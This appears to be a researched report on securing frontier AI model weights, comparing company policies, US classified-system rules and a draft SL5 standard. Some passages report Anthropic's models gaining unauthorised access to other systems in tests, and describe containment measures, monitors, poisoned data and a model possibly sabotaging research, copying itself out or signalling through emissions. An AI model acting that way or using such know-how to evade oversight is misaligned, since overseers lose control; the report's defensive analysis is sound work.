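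OpenAI's new monitoring system inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A fast-moving model that has already escaped could do a lot in an hour, so the system works best as a backup to the isolation.

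OpenAI had tightened these rules further by November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order research jobs to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

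OpenAI designed most of these measures to contain its models, and only some of them also protect against theft. An isolated network makes it harder for an intruder to send weights out, and reducing permanent privileges limits the access a hacker can take over. But monitoring a model's activity will not detect an employee copying its files. Since July, OpenAI has told the public much more about containing its models than about protecting them from theft.

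Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company then paused its internal cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training, and added monitoring before resuming most of the work, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. Some of the riskiest training environments were still on hold at the end of August.

### How the policies compare

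Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, is tied more directly to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version recommended security at about SL2 for models that crossed its cyber thresholds and reserved SL3 and SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

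| Company | Does cyber ability alone call for more protection? | What the policy asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No | ASL-3 for current models; about SL4 recommended to the whole industry at two other thresholds |
| OpenAI (version 2, now under revision) | Yes | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Yes | About SL2 at the cyber thresholds; up to SL4 for automated AI research |

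The three companies agree on more than the table shows. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Every policy it examined committed the developer to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. But when Anthropic and Google DeepMind name a RAND level near the top of the scale, they cite biology or automated research, and neither asks for SL4 on the grounds that a model can write exploits.

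Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some of this openness by making frontier developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a model may be stolen before these rules apply to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European laws, applies to the company's released models but covers models in internal use only in some cases.

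### Outside estimates and a dispute about cloud staff

The clearest outside estimate is more than a year old. It comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. In *Security*, a talk published on 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart also said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, which breaks one of RAND's rules for SL2.

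Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate, since no company publishes its level. As a campaigner for better security, Thiergart may also be inclined to see current security as poor. However, Anthropic's account is consistent with the estimate. ASL-3, which was new when Thiergart spoke, covers criminals and corporate spies but not targeted attacks by states. That is roughly the boundary between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic still excluded such attacks in August 2026. Its controls have probably improved in the meantime, but the company does not claim to have reached the next level.

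Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even its own standard. The company runs its models partly on computers owned by large cloud providers, some of which build competing models. One critic argued in an online debate that senior or technical staff at these providers might be able to access the weights. If so, Anthropic would not be protected against corporate espionage, which ASL-3 is supposed to cover. Anthropic's side replied that the policy did not cover this threat, and that the May 2025 change on insiders had made this clear.

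The critic was not persuaded, and took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people, not employees of Amazon or Google. The exclusion for highly sophisticated attackers did not seem to apply either, because a cloud company's staff would not need state backing. The argument partly depends on facts that outsiders cannot check, such as how many data-centre managers and executives at the providers have authorised access to the weights. The debate ended unresolved.

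Anthropic does require its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and an approval process for access. That answers part of the criticism, if the partners comply. But the weights are still only as safe as the least secure company that holds them. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 Risk Report says that protecting the weights is getting harder partly because Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some of which have less mature security than others.

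### Known thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. The leaks of the Meta and Mistral models are consistent with this finding because the weights came from outsiders who had been given a copy, not from a break-in to the developer's systems.

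The best-documented incidents of 2026 also did not involve outsiders stealing model weights. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview without permission in April did not get its weights, according to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's findings. The July incident at OpenAI began with the company's own agents. But thieves have taken other secrets from AI companies. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, even though many people regard Google as one of the most secure companies in the industry.

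The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the defences work. A company might not notice that a skilled intruder had copied its weights, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A state that stole the weights would gain nothing by announcing the theft.

The past may be a poor guide because the reasons to steal weights are getting stronger. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects this as a side effect of its other protections. As the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, people who want to use its models without safeguards have fewer alternatives to theft.

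## What does the US government require of systems that hold classified information?

The US government has spent decades trying to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services, which Anthropic does not claim it can stop. Its rules cover the information, the computers, the building, the staff and every connection to another network. An official must also approve a system before it can hold classified information. These requirements normally don't apply to an AI company's own data centre, because they protect information that belongs to the government.

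### What counts as classified

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, still set the rules for classification in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system. The order, as published on the White House's *21st Century Government* web page, sets three levels. An official may mark information Confidential if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Anyone in significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and anyone in doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Anthropic did the opposite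 with ASL-3, applying the stricter level as a precaution when it was unsure.

Compartments restrict access further. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, and a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval for each compartment. Special access programmes work similarly for other sensitive projects, such as secret weapons.

Information must also fall into one of eight categories. One of these covers the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that matter to national security, so a flaw in a military network can be classified. But the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers normally don't meet this requirement, and neither does an exploit that a private customer gets from a commercial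 model, however dangerous it is. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even when a private person produces it.

A government contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry its markings forward, so a summary that a model writes from Secret files is also Secret. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new, as a list of every unpatched machine on a military base might.

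### How an agency chooses its controls

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses the term "national security systems" for computers that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The rules for these systems also bind contractors that run them for an agency (National Law Review, 2026).

An agency starts with Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The safeguards, called controls, include checking a user's identity and watching a door with a camera. The catalogue groups them into 20 families, and no system needs every control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) decides otherwise.

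CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), is the CNSS instruction on choosing security controls. An agency gives each system three ratings of low, moderate or high, for the harm that would follow if information got out (confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity) and if the system stopped working (availability). Each rating determines only the controls for that kind of harm, whereas in ordinary federal systems the highest of the three determines all the controls. A store of model weights, for example, might rate high for confidentiality and moderate for availability, because a day's outage would do less harm than a theft.

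CNSS assumes that every organisation has insider threats and that advanced attackers may already be inside its systems, but it describes the resulting controls as minimal protection. These controls do not cover classified information by themselves, so a supplement, the Classified Information Overlay, adds what classified systems need. NIST's *Closed Isolated Network Overlay* draws on this supplement for networks with no outside connections.

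Some of these rules may soon change. The June memorandum cancelled the 1990 directive that gave CNSS its authority to issue CNSSI 1253. It gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing rules and another 90 to withdraw or revise them, so the final deadline is about 9 December 2026.

### What each cloud tier adds

Agencies rarely assess a commercial cloud service from scratch, because the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets them share one assessment. FedRAMP's High tier covers unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adds its own impact levels, which its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) defines up to Secret.

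| Tier | What it may hold | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The most sensitive unclassified federal data | A shared assessment against NIST controls |
| Impact Level 5 (IL5) | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Defense Department requirements, including stronger separation from customers outside the federal government |
| Impact Level 6 (IL6) | Classified information up to Secret | A dedicated cloud, in approved buildings, from a provider under federal contract |
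| "Impact Level 7" | The most highly classified information | Separate rules for those networks |

The largest step is from IL5 to IL6. At IL6, the entire infrastructure must be separate from the provider's other systems, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, so a provider cannot reach that level by tightening the settings on its ordinary cloud. A Defense Department rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024) also requires the building to be approved for information at least as highly classified as anything the cloud will store. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore runs a separate Secret Region for IL6, while its GovCloud handles IL4 and IL5.

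IL7 is only a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The department's cloud guide does not cover missions above Secret, according to the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's IT.

Though IL6 is near the top of the scale, it accommodates systems rated only moderate for confidentiality and integrity. Microsoft notes that a Secret label does not by itself require a high rating. An agency that rated a model's weights high for confidentiality would need more than the standard IL6 package.

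### Buildings and leaked signals

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building where staff may store, discuss or process sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the requirements for SCIFs. Secret information that is not SCI needs an approved building but not necessarily a SCIF.

ICD 705 covers wall and door construction, intrusion alarms, entry control, soundproofing and protection against leaked signals, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that adapts government rules for AI companies. Computers and their cables give off faint radio and electrical signals, from which a nearby listener can sometimes reconstruct data. The countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include metal shielding and filters on the power supply. Designers also separate "red" areas,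 where secrets may appear in readable form, from "black" areas, which have no network path to the red ones.

A SCIF can be a small office where a few analysts read reports, but an AI data centre needs far more power, cooling, deliveries and maintenance visits. Thiergart and colleagues think ICD 705 may need an update and extra rules for AI data centres before it can support security at RAND's top level.

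### Encryption

Classified networks connect sites around the world, and some of their traffic crosses lines the government does not own. Type 1 encryptors make this possible by encrypting data before it leaves the protected site, so an outsider who taps the line cannot read it. The NSA approves these devices for classified information and controls their keys. The June White House memorandum confirms the NSA director as the authority on cryptography for all national security systems, responsible for designing and delivering keys and for approving equipment.

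Agencies can sometimes use commercial products instead if they put one layer of encryption inside another. The NSA's "Rule of Two" calls for two independent layers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

Encryption protects data sent over a network or stored on a disk much better than data in use. Ordinary processors hold a model's weights in readable form while the model answers a question, so anyone with enough control of the machine can copy them. Protecting the weights therefore still depends on a secure building and trustworthy staff.

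### Clearances and insiders

A clearance is a decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. Investigators check the applicant's past, including criminal records, finances and foreign contacts, and automated checks continue after the clearance is granted. Normally only US citizens can hold one, which would exclude many researchers at companies that recruit worldwide. A government agency or an already cleared contractor also has to sponsor the company for work that requires access to classified information, so a company cannot obtain clearances just to vet its staff.

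A person with a security clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. This rule is meant to stop one dishonest employee from taking everything, but it is hard to enforce on a large shared network, where administrators need wide access to keep the machines running.

Executive Order 13587, issued in October 2011, required agencies to name a senior official responsible for protecting and sharing classified information and to set up programmes to detect and prevent insider threats, according to Defense Daily. Monitoring software on classified networks can record what people open, print and copy. A company could do much of this without government help, but it has no access to the government's records on applicants.

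### Transfers and approval

Information sometimes must move between networks of different classification. Staff may carry it on a disk or send it through a cross-domain solution, a gateway that inspects each file and passes only permitted types. Some gateways allow traffic in one direction only. The main risk in moving an unclassified file up to a Secret network is bringing in malicious software. Moving a file down could let a secret out, so it usually needs closer review. The NSA tests the gateways and sets the requirements for them through the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS).

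Finally, the system must be authorised before it can operate. NIST's risk process has seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. Assessors report whether each control works. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is, signs an authorisation to operate, often with conditions and a list of repairs.

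The official who authorises a system answers to the agency whose secrets are at stake, and the supplier cannot make the decision itself. The AI companies, by contrast, write their own standards and mostly judge their own compliance. But an authorised system can still have serious weaknesses, because authorisation is a judgement about risk, and an official under pressure to deliver a useful tool may accept more risk.

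### One model on a Secret network

Suppose an army command wants a commercial model to search its Secret files. The command first rates the new system under CNSSI 1253 and writes the necessary controls into its request to suppliers, as older DoD guidance on buying outside IT services requires. The AI company then needs a contract, either directly or through a cloud provider that already runs a classified service. Going through a cloud provider is easier for a company with few cleared staff.

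The command also checks that the cloud service where it will run the model is listed at Level 6 in DISA's catalogue of approved services and has enough suitable processors. Because the cloud's approval does not cover everything inside it, the command's own official must still authorise the particular system, including its model, search software and user accounts.

Next, someone transfers the weights to the Secret network. Because the weights are still unclassified, they can go through a gateway or on a drive. Staff check the files for tampering and malicious code, although no known scan can reliably find harmful behaviour trained into a model. A drive that connects to a Secret system normally takes on the same classification, so the company cannot simply take it back afterwards. Each new version of the model has to go through the same process.

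On the Secret network, the model runs without its usual link to the company. Safeguard classifiers work only if someone has installed them there too. The company's ordinary staff cannot read the logs, spot misuse or close an account. If the command asks for exploits, the limits on what the model will produce depend on the contract, the installed software and the government's own supervision.

When a model is put on a Secret network, at least two organisations hold its weights. The cloud provider or agency that runs the network's machines holds one copy, and the contract determines who may inspect, adapt or delete it. The AI company keeps the original in the commercial data centres that serve its other customers. The Secret network therefore protects the army's files and the copy of the weights stored there, but a thief could still try to steal another copy.

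If the army trained its copy on Secret documents, someone might be able to recover secrets from the new weights, so the army would probably have to treat those weights as Secret. The company could then lose access to that version of its model, though it would still hold the original.

### Deployments so far

The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI staff arrived there in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's strongest models. They came to install the model on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet.

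Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Researchers at three nuclear laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI had released its next major model, GPT-5, three weeks before the announcement.

Moving Venado to a classified network cut off several unclassified research projects it had been supporting, which is one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers. Demand from those who kept access was immediately overwhelming. The laboratory's head of high-performance computing told Vox it was surprising how fast people came to depend on the model.

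In this case, the second copy of the weights is on a government computer that a contractor operates for the Department of Energy. OpenAI kept its own copies to serve the public.

The Pentagon has since begun a much larger effort, announcing agreements on 1 May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. Anthropic was excluded after a contract dispute over possible ethical limits on the use of AI in war and surveillance, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Such limits matter more on a classified network, where a company can see little of how its customer uses the model.

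Breaking Defense described the eight companies' AI as approved for these networks, but the War Department promised only that the companies would provide resources to deploy it. Even with an agreement, each system still needs authorisation. The department did not announce who would hold the weights. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was also unclear how the military would use the tools.

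Most military use of commercial AI has been on an unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months. OpenAI announced in February that it was bringing ChatGPT to the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but this did not put the model on a Secret network. In March, ISOO (2026) issued guidance to agencies on using AI with classified and other controlled information.

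A third arrangement, an AI cloud for intelligence and defence agencies, is still only planned. CoreWeave, which rents AI processors to leading AI companies, and Leidos, a large defence contractor, announced it on 30 July 2026. CoreWeave would run its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres, and Leidos would help with accreditation and handle secure architecture and cyber operations. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, writes that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. The services would include training and adapting models, and simulated networks for testing attacks and defences. CoreWeave (2026) gave no opening date and said that deployment would depend on the agencies' needs and federal funding.

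If this cloud opens, agencies could use a strong model for sensitive cyber work without sending their requests to a commercial data centre. The cloud would not move the AI companies' own training or public services into SCIFs.

### Known failures

The classification system developed to protect information that relatively few people needed, such as war plans, codes and the names of spies. It works best when an agency can limit who sees a secret and does not need to work quickly. Its worst public failures have mostly involved people who already had access.

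| When | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | An infected USB drive spread malware to US Central Command's classified and unclassified networks | The clean-up took about 14 months |
| 2010 | Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks | More than 700,000 documents |
| 2013 | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave secret files to journalists | About 1.5 million documents taken, by a congressional committee's estimate |
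| 2016 | Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017 | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, by the CIA's estimate |
| 2016–2017 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA exploits | One of them helped the WannaCry malware infect more than 200,000 computers |
| 2022–2023 | Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted intelligence on the chat service Discord | Hundreds of documents |

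Manning's leak led to the 2011 order on insider threats, but the order did not stop Snowden, Schulte or Teixeira. In Teixeira's case, people did not enforce the existing need-to-know rule. His superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and some failed to report it properly.

The CIA theft is the closest match to the problem of exploit-writing models, because the stolen material was tools for breaking into computers. An internal CIA review in 2017 found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the affected system had no effective controls on removable drives. The system also did not monitor users' activity, and the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year after it happened. The CIA had cleared staff, secure buildings and an isolated network, but it lacked some of the controls that Anthropic lists under ASL-3.

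The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's exploits. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

These cases do not show how often the system works. Millions of Americans hold clearances and very few leak, but some thefts by foreign governments may never become public. Isolation from the internet probably stops many attacks that would succeed against an ordinary company. It gives much less protection against a cleared employee who copies files onto a drive, and a few drives could hold a model's weights.

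## What would hosting that resists a state look like?

A foreign intelligence service can combine hacking, bribery, burglary and tampered equipment in one operation, so a system that resists it has to protect against all of them, including theft by a trusted employee with a few drives. The most detailed public design is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It assumes an attacker in OC5, RAND's strongest class, with about 1,000 experts, years to work, up to $1 billion, and access that its state has built up over decades.

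The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. About 100 people now work on its technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, although neither has necessarily endorsed the text. The task force wants companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to have it running within six months of that decision, but it isn't asking them to adopt it now.

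Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of controls. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in ten families. Most of the remaining requirements would come from existing high-security rules. An update on 4 June 2026 left the version number unchanged, according to *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a page that accompanies the draft.

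The main intended user is an AI company close to fully automating its own research. Such a company would get more value from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. The draft therefore protects research code and ideas, the data that goes into a model, and the answers that come out, as well as the weights. It also guards against sabotage. Thiergart argues that a country whose models had already caught up would still have a strong reason to damage a competitor's work, perhaps so subtly that nobody noticed at first.

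Each company decides which of its models need this protection. A company could include a model that writes exploits, but the task force did not design the network for a product with outside customers.

### The network and its weight enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. Encrypted lines can still join several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Every terminal must be in a hardened room, so researchers could not log in from home.

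Weight enclaves are isolated sections inside this network. They hold the weights of protected models and the systems that must read those weights directly to train, run or study the internals of a model. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, which is meant to keep the weights in even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them. Anything too large for that limit, such as a copy of the weights for another site, has to travel on encrypted drives.

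Only software that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Researchers may not write and run code there interactively. Applying these rules everywhere would cripple ordinary research, because researchers constantly try out new code, so the draft moves their experiments outside the enclave.

Suppose a protected model writes a program to test a faster way to train other models. The program leaves the enclave and runs on a confined machine with few privileges, still within the air-gapped network. If the model's output uses too much of the limited outgoing capacity, the model can send only a short plan, and a weaker model outside the enclave can write the program.

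Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian. Giving each person only part of a cryptographic key can enforce this. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer, in line with the NSA's Rule of Two.

### Rooms and people

The hardened rooms, called Red Zones, follow the government's rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a small vestibule with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

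The rooms have TEMPEST shielding, and the machines that process the weights sit in shielded racks that must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues want this second layer partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its machine's electromagnetic emissions.

Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearances. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 and above must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 must accept further restrictions that continue after they leave. The company repeats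 its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Every terminal is in a Red Zone, so, read literally, the rule would require each researcher to have either a constant escort or SenL-5, the top rating, which is meant for custodians. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to give that rating to far more people than need to handle the weights. RAND suggested a maximum of 50 people working directly with weights even at SL3. A later version of the design may need separate rules for rooms that contain only terminals.

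### Chips that keep their own host out

Specialised processors called accelerators do most of the calculation in an AI data centre. An ordinary computer, the host, loads their programs and passes data to and from them, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to reach the weights.

Under the draft, the accelerator no longer has to trust its host. It uses a key built in during manufacture to prove its identity and show that it started up with approved software. Weights and requests arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result before restoring access. Data also stays encrypted on the links between accelerators. But the weights must be readable inside the chip while it works, so the chip also has to resist physical tampering and may erase its secrets when it detects an attempt.

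Current commercial accelerators do only part of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, and chip makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference covers both building the protection into the accelerator and extending it from the main processor. SL5 requires it to be built into the accelerator.

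An attacker who controls the host could also try to run permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences. The chip could check the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, or the company could allow only larger bundles of operations that it has checked as a whole. Bundling would not require the chip maker's help, but it might make the software harder to build.

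A more radical option is the secure weight module, a version of the sealed device RAND proposed in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant box that stores the weights and does all the calculation inside. One area of memory holds the weights and can be written only once. Requests and answers use a separate area, and the fixed paths between the two cannot carry the weights. The chip can run the model but has no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights.

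This would give attackers much less to attack than today's protected processors, which depend on dozens of components. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming to lose less than 10% of performance. They think the complete module is several years from production, and cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would by itself take 18 months to 4 years. Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because the model's answers still have to leave it.

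### Comparison with classified systems

The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes SL5 as starting from IL6, with some different choices and new controls. Its building rules come from ICD 705. The draft is stricter than these rules in several technical areas but weaker wherever a company would need powers that only the government has.

| Subject | Rules for classified systems | SL5 draft | How SL5 compares |
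|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | IL6, which combines FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 and other requirements | IL6 as the starting point; detailed mapping still to come | Borrows |
| Building | ICD 705 | The parts of ICD 705 that fit the threat | Borrows |
| Outside connections | Approved gateways to other networks | None | Stricter |
| Outgoing data | Checks on what leaves | Checks, plus a hardware speed limit around the weights | Stricter |
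| Cables leaving the secure area | Physical protection for unencrypted traffic | Physical protection for all weight-enclave traffic, even if encrypted | Stricter |
| Leaked signals | Shielding and filters for the room | The same, plus shielded racks for the weights | Stricter |
| Accelerators | No special rule in IL6 or ICD 705 | Chips that keep the host out | Stricter, but no suitable commercial chip exists |
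| Incoming data | Scans for malicious code | Scans, plus screening for content that could corrupt or mislead a model | Stricter, but reliable screening does not exist |
| Encryption between sites | NSA Type 1 devices, or two layers of approved commercial products | Two commercial devices validated to a US standard, FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | Weaker than Type 1 |
| Staff | Government investigation and clearance | Private vetting | Weaker |
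| Approval of the site | A government official | The company's own security chief or site manager | Weaker |

The SL5 draft has a stricter cable rule than the one for SCIFs, where encrypted data may travel over an ordinary cable. Any weight-enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone must be encrypted and also run through hardened conduit or carriers with alarms. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly between a remote data centre and an office in San Francisco. The draft does not make clear whether a model's answer to a distant researcher counts as enclave traffic.

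A company cannot fix the weaker areas just by spending more. It cannot grant government clearances, and only the government and its contractors can get the NSA's Type 1 devices. Thiergart and colleagues say Type 1 may be preferable if the government cooperates. They also leave open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

A spy who becomes a custodian of the model's weights can pass the outer doors and help approve operations on the weights. The two-person rule and the limit on data transfer speed still help, but the spy's colleague must be trustworthy, and the company must control storage drives carefully because data carried out on a drive bypasses that limit.

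### What is still unsolved

Training one model in several data centres at once would be difficult under the draft, because the sites normally exchange large updates throughout training, and these would exceed the enclaves' limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its attempts at tasks, the sites could work separately and exchange updates on drives once a day. If that failed, the company might have to do all the training in one building.

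A fast direct link between enclaves would avoid the problem, but the task force does not know whether a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in series. The same doubt applies to the encrypted lines it already allows between sites in the wider network. If an attacker broke the encryption on those lines, research and model outputs would be exposed, but the enclaves' separate boundaries should still protect the weights.

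Incoming data is another weakness, because an attacker can hide something harmful in the outside text and code a model needs. Poisoned training data could give a model hidden harmful behavior, and a file could contain instructions meant to mislead a model that reads it. The draft requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate area until automated screening clears it. People then review what the screening flags, or a sample if there is too much. Companies must also record which version of the detector checked each item, so that they can repeat the check when detectors improve.

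Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best current detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Human review doesn't solve this, because the detector won't flag a good attack, and people could only ever read a tiny fraction of a large model's training data.

The draft also treats AI models as a possible insider threat, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Many of the defences against spies would also help against this, but version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for it. Thiergart thinks no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, though strong containment could delay its escape.

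Vetting may be the hardest part to do without the government. A company can use only information lawfully available to it, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can watch employees. Gekker and colleagues note that government investigators can inquire more deeply and that lying to them can have legal consequences as well as costing someone their job.

Ordinary clearances would not suit the industry either. They exclude many foreign researchers and, in Thiergart's view, take too long to obtain. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could carry out selected checks, such as looking for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a full clearance. Companies would get some of the benefit of clearances and keep more of their staff, but the government would still need to decide how to check people who have spent most of their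 lives abroad.

It would also be hard to test whether a finished site reached SL5. According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial team can fully imitate a top state operation. They recommend new specifications for such tests and government help with the strongest ones. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from some of these recommendations. They disclose the conflict, and independent reviewers checked the paper. Despite the conflict, their point about commercial testers is plausible, since no private firm has a spy agency's legal powers or secret tools.

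The June update did not settle these problems. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists vetting, screening and long-distance links as major uncertainties.

### Timetable and cost

The danger the standard is meant to address might arrive before the target of 2028 or 2029. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate research as soon as early 2027. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, where the task force began, says SL5 will probably come after automated research unless something changes.

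Even 2029 may be optimistic. In 2024, RAND estimated about five years, which implies that date, but Gekker and colleagues still wrote of a "five-plus-year timeline" in 2026. The dates may differ partly because the goals differ. The task force wants companies to have the option of protecting their most important internal work, which is easier than moving every model and customer to SL5.

The promise of activation within six months also depends on years of preparation, because a company cannot build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip that quickly. Chip makers must add the security features before they send a design to the factory, so their customers need to ask for them early.

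Some preparation costs little. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to AI companies' security chiefs, suggests installing extra network cables before anyone needs them. With employees' consent, a company could also record which websites they use at work to find out what an air gap would disrupt.

The task force has moved from writing requirements to building prototypes. It is making mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. Its plans include measuring how an air gap affects researchers' productivity and developing "AI705", apparently a version of ICD 705 for AI. A separate group, the Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure computing clusters, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

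Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a much larger effort led by the White House over two to three years. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights, argues that companies will not invest enough on their own. They bear only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo's plan has five parts:

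- **Hardware:** The government would fund research on secure chips and share some of its own anti-tamper technology, which it has sometimes kept secret.
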